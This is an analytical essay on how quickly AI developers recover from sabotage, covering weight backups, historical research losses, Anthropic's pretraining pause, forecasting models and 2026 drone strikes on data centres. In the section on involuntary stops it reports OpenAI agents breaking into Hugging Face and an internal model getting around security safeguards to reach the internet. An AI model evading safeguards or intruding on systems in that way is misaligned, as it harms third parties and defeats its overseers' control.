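In small experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3 times to 26 times when the runs became thirty times larger. Suppose one developer uses transformers, a rival knows only the older design, and each has enough compute for the larger run. An attack then leaves the developer with a thirtieth of its chips. If the transformer's advantage stayed at 26 times, the developer's knowledge would nearly make up for the lost chips, and it would have 87% of the rival's effective compute. But the advantage is only 6.3 times at the smaller size, so the developer has 21%.

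No serious rival today is limited to designs from before the transformer. Leading developers' methods differ by much less than that, so the developer would lose less of its advantage in a real attack.

A developer confined to small runs would probably also see slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100-fold of the gain without invoking scale. Over the same eleven years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year, so the saving on a later rerun would be modest.

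Finding new methods takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

By this formula, a developer that keeps its whole staff but loses half its R&D compute continues at 73% of its former pace. If it loses 90% of its compute, it continues at 35%. If it loses half its staff but no compute, it continues at 68%. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula probably overstates the harm from a short outage, because researchers with no machines can still do useful work for a few weeks, such as writing code and analysing old results.

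Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more optimistic about research with little compute. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation much. Such a cap resembles an attack that destroys part of a developer's hardware.

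Barnett and Gundlach may both be right, since Barnett measured the resources needed to discover a method and Gundlach's team measured how much the method helps at different scales. A team with few chips could keep discovering methods that it cannot yet use. How much that matters depends on how soon the team can get more chips. Many chips are outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five frontier developers with the most compute together use less than half of the world's AI compute.

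### Fewer copies are harder to steal and easier to destroy

Each extra copy of a model's weights makes the model easier to steal but harder to destroy, because a thief needs only one copy while a saboteur has to destroy every copy.

Suppose that each copy has a 2% chance per year of theft and a 2% chance of destruction, and that the copies are independent. With *n* copies,

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

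chance of losing every copy = 0.02<sup>*n*</sup>

With one copy, the chance of theft and the chance of losing everything are both 2%. With three copies, the chance of theft rises to almost 6%, and the chance of losing everything falls to 8 in a million. That looks like a very good tradeoff for anyone who worries about destruction at all.

The copies won't be fully independent, because one administrator's account or one piece of storage software may control them all. If we add a 0.5% chance per year that someone destroys every copy together, the second copy cuts the total risk of loss from about 2.5% to a little over 0.5%. The third hardly changes it, and each extra copy adds nearly 2 percentage points to the risk of theft. On these made-up numbers, a developer should keep two copies and focus on making sure that no single person or system can reach both.

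Extra backups of a model's weights protect against loss but give thieves more copies to steal. Encryption reduces this trade-off. A thief can't use an encrypted backup without the key, so the developer can keep several. The key needs the same protection against theft and loss, but it is tiny, and the developer can split it so that several people have to cooperate to use it. Copies in use remain exposed, because a chip has to hold the weights in readable form to compute with them.

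For a developer in a race, theft is often worse than sabotage. A developer loses at most the time for a rerun if a saboteur destroys its weights, but it may lose its whole lead if a rival steals them, even though it still has the model. It would therefore be reasonable for developers to keep very few copies of their most advanced unreleased models, which are the models a MAIM attacker would most want to destroy. A state that pushes its companies to guard against espionage could unintentionally make them easier to sabotage.

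### What a victim can get from others

A developer can recover some of what it lost from outside the company. Denain and Wu describe how companies behind the frontier learn from those ahead of them by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves and training on its output (distillation). Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation.

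A company that can copy should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is barely above OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how much progress a victim can lose. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A developer that lost all its models but kept its staff and computers could download one of these and continue from there. It would lose about a year of progress at worst, and probably less, since larger open models are also available.

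The leading developer benefits least from outside help, because nobody else has published its newest methods and no rival's model is good enough to replace its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much a leading company keeps secret. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

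Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could learn something useful from a few passages of a report. Insights that short are easy to back up and very hard to destroy. But if an attack wiped them out, along with the people who knew them, the company could not find them in anyone else's papers. A developer some months behind the frontier could recover much more of what it lost from public sources, but under MAIM the leader is the more likely target.

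## What happened to research when equipment was destroyed, and when people were lost?

In most wars, countries lose scientists and laboratories at the same time, so it is hard to tell which loss harms research more. German and Austrian universities lost them at different times. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable, but left their laboratories intact. About ten years later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings, while most of the remaining scientists survived.

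### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these events as a natural experiment. He followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from 1926 to 1980 and measured their output by their scientists' publications. Departments lost anywhere from none to a large share of their scientists, and the bombing was just as uneven. Neither the government nor the bomber crews picked departments by how well their research was going, so Waldinger could attribute much of the difference in later output to the losses.

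Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and to about the 48th after losing the buildings.

Departments that lost scientists to the dismissals in the 1930s still published less in 1980, whereas the effect of the bombing faded. Losing a star did far more harm than losing an average scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department without its stars would have found it harder to hire good people for decades, which probably explains much of the lasting damage.

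The results don't show that losing equipment does little harm, though. Waldinger's observations are about ten years apart, and the first one after the bombing is from 1950, so a department that took four years to resume work after the war would look much like one that took four months. AI methods improve so quickly that this difference could decide a race.

How long the damage lasted also depended on what Germany and Austria could replace. Governments paid to rebuild the universities, but few of the scientists who went abroad came back. If nobody had rebuilt the laboratories, the bombing would presumably have had a lasting effect too. Much of Germany was in ruins in 1945, so even departments with intact buildings were struggling, and comparing them with departments that lost theirs may understate the harm from bombing.

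Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a more recent case, caused both kinds of loss at once. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer research papers. The war had damaged 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Collaboration with Russian scientists also fell by more than 40%, so some of the drop may have come from lost collaboration rather than from damaged buildings or departing staff.

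### Would people matter four times as much in AI?

In Waldinger's data, losing a given percentage of scientists did four times as much immediate harm as losing the same percentage of buildings. The ratio is probably much lower in AI. Mathematicians in the 1930s needed almost no equipment, and most physicists needed far less than they do now, whereas AI developers can spend more on research compute than on staff.

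Two rough calculations give an idea of the difference. One uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. The other assumes, as economists often do, that each input's exponent equals its share of spending. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, so its exponents would be 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for staff.

| Basis | Effect of losing 10% of people | Effect of losing 10% of buildings or compute |
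|---|---|---|
| Waldinger's departments | output falls by 0.2 standard deviations | output falls by 0.05 standard deviations |
| Greenblatt's formula | pace falls by 5.6% | pace falls by 4.6% |
| MiniMax's spending | pace falls by 2.6% | pace falls by 7.6% |

Greenblatt's formula implies that people matter slightly more than compute, while MiniMax's spending implies that they matter much less. The spending shares are a particularly rough guide, because a star researcher may be worth far more to a developer than their salary suggests. But only a very large correction would bring the ratio back to four to one.

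Waldinger's finding about persistence carries over better. A developer with money can order new chips, even if they take a long time to arrive. It can hire new researchers too, but the best ones choose an employer partly for the colleagues they would have.

People and equipment are also harder to separate in AI research than they were in the 1940s. Because AI systems do part of the research, a developer that loses half its chips also loses some of its research workforce. It regains that part of the workforce as soon as new chips arrive, provided a copy of the weights survives.

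### Why devastated countries recover

Long before Waldinger, John Stuart Mill asked in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) why countries that an enemy has laid waste often recover within a few years. He argued that people constantly use up food, tools and materials and make new ones. He thought most of England's wealth, by value, was less than twelve months old, so an invading army mostly destroys things that the inhabitants would soon have used up and replaced.

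Mill's claim depends on most of the population surviving, with its skills and enough food to keep working. He also assumed that the land was undamaged and that the more durable buildings were mostly still usable. Even then, people go without things while they replace what they lost.

Much of this fits AI. A model is short-lived wealth, because its developer soon replaces it with a better one. If an attack destroys a model that the developer would have retired in six months, the developer loses six months of use, which may be worth much less than the model cost to train. Repeating the training run may take compute away from customers and experiments. Mill's assumption about durable buildings is the most likely to fail, because a large data centre takes about two years to build.

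Mill explained how a country regains its former wealth, but a developer in a race also has to catch up with rivals that kept advancing.

### Bombed Japanese cities

In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2001) studied whether bombed Japanese cities caught up with the others. American bombers targeted 66 cities in the Second World War, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. About 80% of the 300 cities in the study were virtually untouched.

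Davis and Weinstein compared how each city's share of the population changed between 1940 and 1947 with how it changed between 1947 and 1960. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings. They estimated a coefficient that would be 0 if cities regained none of their lost share and −1 if they regained all of it.

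The estimate was −1.0, so the typical city had fully recovered its relative size by 1960. After adjusting for how fast each city was growing before the war, the estimate was −0.76 for 1960 and reached −1.0 for 1965. Government rebuilding grants made little difference. They accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by between 55% and 96%.

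The cities did catch up, but it took 15 to 20 years and relied on people surviving. In the 144 cities with casualties, about 1% of residents died on average, and most of the missing population had fled and could come home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test, because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer.

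Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered because their locations had lasting advantages, such as a coast, a river or flat land. An AI developer has few such advantages. Cheap electricity and good universities may be the nearest equivalents, and they would help a country regain its place in AI more than they would help any one company.

Later research is more mixed. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) covered eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and found that a bombed city typically regained both its population and its share of manufacturing. But Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm which found that West German cities recovered much as Japan's had, while East German cities did not. This suggests that recovery also depends on the economic system the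 survivors live under.

Recovery may also depend on what people expect others to do. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years. In its model, people and firms benefit from being near one another, so they return to the centre if they expect others to return. The model also has a stable outcome in which the centre never recovers. After an attack, researchers at an AI developer would face a similar choice, since staying is more attractive if their best colleagues are staying too.

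### Skill that nobody has written down

The recoveries that Mill described relied on survivors who still had their skills. In the 1990s the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a country could lose the skill to make nuclear weapons even without an attack. They meant tacit knowledge, which documents can't fully convey, as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains.

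The physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

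MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, even if every document survived. A later team would have to reinvent much of the work. Ritchie (2023) also says in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the erosion of tacit knowledge helps make disarmament harder to reverse.

The history of later programmes partly supports them. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to develop and test its own bomb. But it also had to build reactors to make plutonium, so a lack of skill was only part of the reason it took that long.

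AI researchers have a lot of tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which results from small trials will hold up in a large run. But they leave behind much more work that others can use than bomb designers did. For example, another team can run a working training program without fully understanding it.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's Trident missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. This was not sabotage, unlike the Stuxnet worm's attack on Iran's centrifuges. In 2000 the United States decided to make more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

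By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US stockpile, no longer knew how to make the material. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a 2009 government audit, which found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* describes how the weapons laboratories tried building a new plant, making small amounts at a temporary site and developing a safer substitute. The new plant cost $50 million. Engineers still failed to duplicate the material in a series of attempts over several years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

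According to a Los Alamos journal article reprinted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, the problem arose because the modern process removed an essential impurity found in the original ingredients. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so keeping them on would not necessarily have prevented the problem, though keeping the old process running might have.

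The NNSA eventually succeeded in remaking Fogbank. In a reply to the audit on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it describes the new material as at least as good as the original. It has also denied losing any crucial skills. People on several sides have used Fogbank in arguments about whether the United States needs new warheads, and Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009) criticised the wider conclusions that the Los Angeles Times drew from the delays. More than a decade of neglect probably delayed the programme by several years without permanently destroying the skill.

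An AI developer is unlikely to leave its training code unused for a decade, and it keeps a record of every change to that code. It could still get a surprise like Fogbank's impurity if an attack forced it to rebuild on different chips, because the old results might have depended on a hardware detail that nobody had noticed.

### How fast skill fades

Fogbank is only one case, and it doesn't show how fast skill disappears. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* estimates that rate from the labour Lockheed used to build nearly all of its 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours per plane as they gain experience. The 112th TriStar took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. But the hours rose again after a slump in air travel cut production.

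Benkard explained this with a model in which experience fades:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft built last month

labour per aircraft ∝ experience<sup>−0.63</sup>

Lockheed slowed its production without a long halt, but the same formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of a complete stop. After a year with no production, 61% of the initial experience would be left.

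| Length of stop | Experience left | Extra labour per aircraft at restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 3% |
| 3 months | 88% | 8% |
| 6 months | 78% | 17% |
| 1 year | 61% | 36% |
| 2 years | 38% | 85% |

In this model, a factory recovers slowly from a halt in production. If it has been producing at a steady rate for a long time, stops for a year and then resumes at the old rate, it still needs 19% more labour per aircraft a year after resuming than before the stop.

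Individual workers probably did not forget that much. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and it often couldn't rehire them when orders picked up. Its union contract also let senior workers move into vacancies and displace junior workers in a layoff. One job opening could affect as many as ten positions and require retraining.

Benkard suggests that forgetting matters most in labour-intensive industries where individual workers do much of the learning and turnover is high. AI research also relies on individual learning, but a developer could keep paying its researchers during a stoppage, and much of what they have learned is in their code. Lockheed's rate of forgetting is therefore probably too high for AI, at least while the staff stay. Even at that rate, a one-month stoppage would reduce experience by only 4%, a much smaller setback than the lost month itself. Fading skill becomes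 a serious problem only if the stoppage lasts a year or so.

Some of this experience would have lost its value even without an attack. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70% of its experience carried over, and the first of these planes took about 25% more labour than an older version would have. AI developers release new models much more often than Lockheed did, so they already have to keep relearning parts of their work.

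The greater danger in a long stoppage is probably that researchers will leave. People who can't run experiments have a good reason to accept a rival's offer. Waldinger's results suggest that if a few stars left, the developer would find it harder to attract good researchers, even after replacing all its chips.

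## How does a lost or postponed run change the date of later capabilities?

Losing a few top researchers can harm a research group for decades, but a developer that loses or postpones one training run keeps its people. They can carry on with other work, so later capabilities may be delayed much less than the run itself. The best evidence for this comes from a delay that a developer chose.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"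 in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right. Amodei was presumably thinking about when Anthropic's next model would be ready, while the AI Futures Project was estimating when AI would reach capabilities that may take several more models.

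### What continues during the six weeks

Anthropic postponed a pre-training run but continued its research, so the run can start with better methods, as can a rerun after an attack. Under Epoch AI's best guess for how fast methods improve, a run that would have taken 90 days with November's methods takes 69 days with January's, so it finishes three weeks late instead of six. It finishes five weeks late at the low end of Epoch AI's range and nine days late at the high end.

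The chips can also do other work in the meantime, such as experiments or post-training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case the postponement would barely delay later capabilities.

AI progress may not require new pre-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for developers to agree on limits to pre-training performance. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pre-trained models into AI that fully automates AI research. Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could use under the limit. A company that dropped the limit could then use them all at once and return to something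 close to the original trend.

For the same reason, annawang would rather delay the use of new models inside a company than delay their training (*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, 2026). People who want to slow AI down see this catch-up as a flaw in their proposals, but it helps the victim of an attack recover.

### How the model gets to 2 to 3 days

The AI Futures Project's model tracks a developer's effective compute, as do the earlier models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. Effective compute depends on the total compute the developer has used for training so far and on how good its training methods are. How fast the methods improve depends on how many experiments researchers can run and how well they choose them. AI systems increasingly help with that choice, and they get better at it as effective compute grows.

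Postponing one pre-training run does not disrupt the experiments, but it makes the AI systems that help with research slightly weaker than they would have been. It also leaves a shortfall in total training compute, which matters less as the total grows.

A simplified calculation with Epoch AI's growth rates shows how quickly the delay shrinks. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute by November, and the total normally grows fivefold a year. Six weeks of growth would add 20 units, so after a six-week stop the developer has 100 units instead of 120. Because its methods kept improving during the stop, it is only about 17 days behind its old schedule. If training then resumes as planned, the developer is still 20 units short a year after the stop began, but it has 480 units instead of 500. Effective compute grows 50-fold a year at these rates, so this 4% shortfall equals about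 four days of progress.

This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate, which may be lower partly because research speeds up in its model, so a developer makes up a given shortfall in less time.

Applying the latest methods to that whole total probably understates the delay. It counts a model trained in June as if a method discovered in December had improved it. A real developer has to use compute to train with the new method before gaining anything from it.

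The model also treats progress as smooth, but developers' capabilities rise in steps as they finish new AI models. If the postponed AI model would have been the first to automate AI research, that milestone is delayed by as long as the AI model is, which could be weeks. The estimate of a few days is more plausible for a milestone several AI models away.

### A wait before each new model

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

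Lifland estimates how much these waits would delay two milestones if developers continued them while AI took over a growing share of AI research. The first is full automation of AI research, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AIs as its only researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

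| Wait before each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A two-week wait therefore causes a much longer delay than a six-week postponement of one run. The comparison is a little unfair, because the wait applies to every new model and the postponement happens only once. But the wait also affects more of the developer's work, since every project that uses AI for research must rely on an older model during the wait.

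The delay stays fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. In effect, research always runs at the pace it would have reached two weeks earlier. If AI did not speed up research at all, this would cost nothing. If research is accelerating, the small losses add up. For a short wait, and assuming that models improve smoothly, the total is roughly

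delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(factor by which research speeds up before the milestone)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 14-day wait then costs 14 days if research becomes 2.7 times as fast by the time of the milestone, and 28 days if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. Longer waits cost somewhat less than the formula implies, because slower research also means that the newest model is less far ahead of the one in use.

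The formula is consistent with the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which considered a similar rule with a nine-month lag and observed that such a rule has the largest effect if AI greatly speeds up AI research. People who doubt that it will should therefore expect to lose little from the rule.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated the effect of the 14-day wait more simply. He supposed that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days (6 × 14). He thought six generations might well be too many. His figure is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found, mainly because in their model research continues during each wait.

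### When research stops too

An attack might stop only a developer's main run, or its experiments too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, draws the same distinction for voluntary pauses, which could cover only the largest training runs or also small-scale capabilities research.

The simplified calculation above can show how much this matters. The table assumes that everything returns to its normal pace after six weeks and that new chips arrive on schedule.

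| What happens for six weeks | Delay when work resumes | Delay a year after the stop began |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops, research continues | 17 days | 4 days |
| Training stops, research runs at half pace | 30 days | 16 days |
| Training and research both stop | 42 days | 29 days |

The gap in training compute matters less as the total grows, but the effect of the missing research does not shrink this way. If a developer's methods are 20% less efficient than they would have been, every later run gets 20% less out of its chips until the researchers catch up. They might catch up fairly quickly if they already know which ideas they want to try.

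*How to pace the US frontier* describes a full pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. Even then, the AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might generate training data to use after the pause. A developer that doesn't expect an attack has no reason to stockpile data this way.

Research may also depend more heavily on compute than the simplified calculation assumes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. It assumes that better methods come only from experiments that use compute. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about experiments is contestable. If the assumption is roughly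 right, an attack that takes away the machines for experiments does much more harm than one that stops a single run.

### How an attack differs from a chosen delay

Anthropic chose when to delay its run and could plan other work for its chips and staff, whereas the victim of an attack has to improvise. The victim may have to keep its chips idle until it knows they are safe, and the engineers who investigate the attack would often otherwise be improving its methods. Unlike Anthropic, the victim may also lose the work done since the last good checkpoint if the attack stops a run partway through.

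Even a voluntary delay can draw people away from capabilities research. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This would slow Anthropic's progress more than the postponed run alone would. A victim that moved researchers into security would also slow down, and might keep them there long after training resumed.

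OpenAI had two less voluntary training stops in 2026, both caused by security problems that didn't destroy any of its computers. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz reported.

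For a victim, then, the 2 to 3 days is closer to a minimum than to a typical delay. A developer that loses six weeks of both training and research starts six weeks behind, and its final delay depends on how quickly its researchers catch up.

### How far to trust the estimates

The AI Futures Project's model recently failed an important test. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They investigated why the forecast was so far off but reached no firm conclusion.

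If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as they now expect, the postponed model matters more than the simplified calculation suggests, because later runs have less time to make up the difference. The next model might also speed up research a good deal by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. If the postponed model would have been a much better researcher, the delay also postpones its help with research by six weeks.

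Other modellers get very different dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by separating two kinds of research judgement: whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at scale, and whether a better score reflects anything of real value. In this version, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if it improves at both equally fast, or in February 2029 if it improves much more slowly at judging real value, which is harder to measure.

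Changing one assumption therefore moves the milestone by 20 months, so the difference between a two-day delay and a ten-day delay deserves little weight. Lifland also stresses that the medians for the longer waits come from wide distributions. The broader conclusion is more secure because it depends only on research continuing while the run waits and on later runs being much larger than the postponed one.

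### Converting a delay into a level

A contest model usually needs to know how strong a developer is on a given date, so a modeller has to convert the delay into a level of capability. The formula for effective compute after a delay that the developer never makes up works for any measure of capability that grows at a steady rate. In terms of doubling time, it becomes

share of undisturbed level = 2<sup>−delay / doubling time</sup>

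If capability doubles every 6 months, a 3-month delay puts a developer half a doubling behind. At every later date, it has 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 71%, of the capability it would otherwise have had.

| Delay never caught up | Share of undisturbed level if capability doubles every 6 months | Share if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 99% | 98% |
| 2 weeks | 95% | 90% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 81% |
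| 6 weeks | 85% | 73% |
| 3 months | 71% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |

Without catch-up, the developer stays at the same share of its undisturbed level, but the absolute gap keeps growing. If the undisturbed level is 4 after one year and 16 after two, a 3-month delay leaves the developer at 71% of that level on both dates, which is 1.2 points short after one year and 4.7 points short after two. With catch-up, the share climbs back towards 100%, so a modeller who uses 71% for every later date is assuming that the developer never makes up any of the lost time.

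The percentage also depends on the measure. Effective compute doubles in about two months, so the same 3-month delay leaves the developer with 38% of what it would otherwise have had. A model with 38% of the effective compute might still do most of the same tasks, so neither percentage shows how much less useful the developer's models are.

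## How long does recovery take when the computers themselves are destroyed?

A developer that stops training for six weeks loses little if it still has its chips. If an attack destroys the chips, the developer also has to replace them. A large data centre takes about two years to build, but the setback may be much shorter because new computers come into use all the time and the developer may be able to take over existing ones. Drones struck data centres in two wars in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how companies recover.

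### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes damage to buildings and power supplies, and water damage from firefighting. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail separately. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline.

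On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE, and it said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will have been offline for about nine months.

Most customers were back at work much sooner. Amazon said they had resumed in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

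The customers who lost data had kept it all in one place. A second copy in a neighbouring zone would not always have saved them, since Amazon said the damage in Bahrain was more than its redundancy could withstand. A developer that kept two copies of its checkpoints in different zones in Bahrain could have lost both.

The attack is weaker evidence of how long rebuilding takes. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets again if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. No company would hurry to install expensive servers under that threat. Amazon could also add capacity elsewhere, since it plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to Haranas. The nine months therefore measure how long one region stayed offline, and Amazon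 probably replaced the lost computing capacity sooner.

### Yandex's supercomputers

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres within four nights, all owned by Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google. Two housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. The machines run on Nvidia A100s, an older American-designed AI chip that Russia can't easily buy.

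A week later, four computing specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) were convinced that Yandex had lost a lot of computing capacity. According to the article, cleaning smoke-damaged machines could take months and replacing their chips could take years. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, but with minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

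On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage. But if the statement is true, the forecasts of a delay lasting years were based on a loss that never happened, and a fire in a data centre is evidently a poor guide to the condition of the chips inside it.

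The supercomputers were still offline when Yandex made that statement, more than two weeks after the strikes. Even an attack that destroys no chips can stop training for weeks if the owner has to move them.

Yandex's other services recovered at very different speeds, but all had their key functions back by 29 October, about three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive, according to Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров «Яндекса» после атак займёт месяцы* (2026). Evidently, Yandex could restore its services on other machines long before it replaced the damaged ones.

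In November Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of customer data in its cloud service and could not recover the other 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) gives these as shares of all customer data in the service. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) gives them as shares of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the overall loss smaller.

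Only customers who had not used Yandex's backup service lost data, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yandex, bulut hizmetindeki verilerin yüzde 97'sine erişimi yeniden sağladı*. Customers previously had to switch the service on themselves, but Yandex has now made it the default for new virtual machines.

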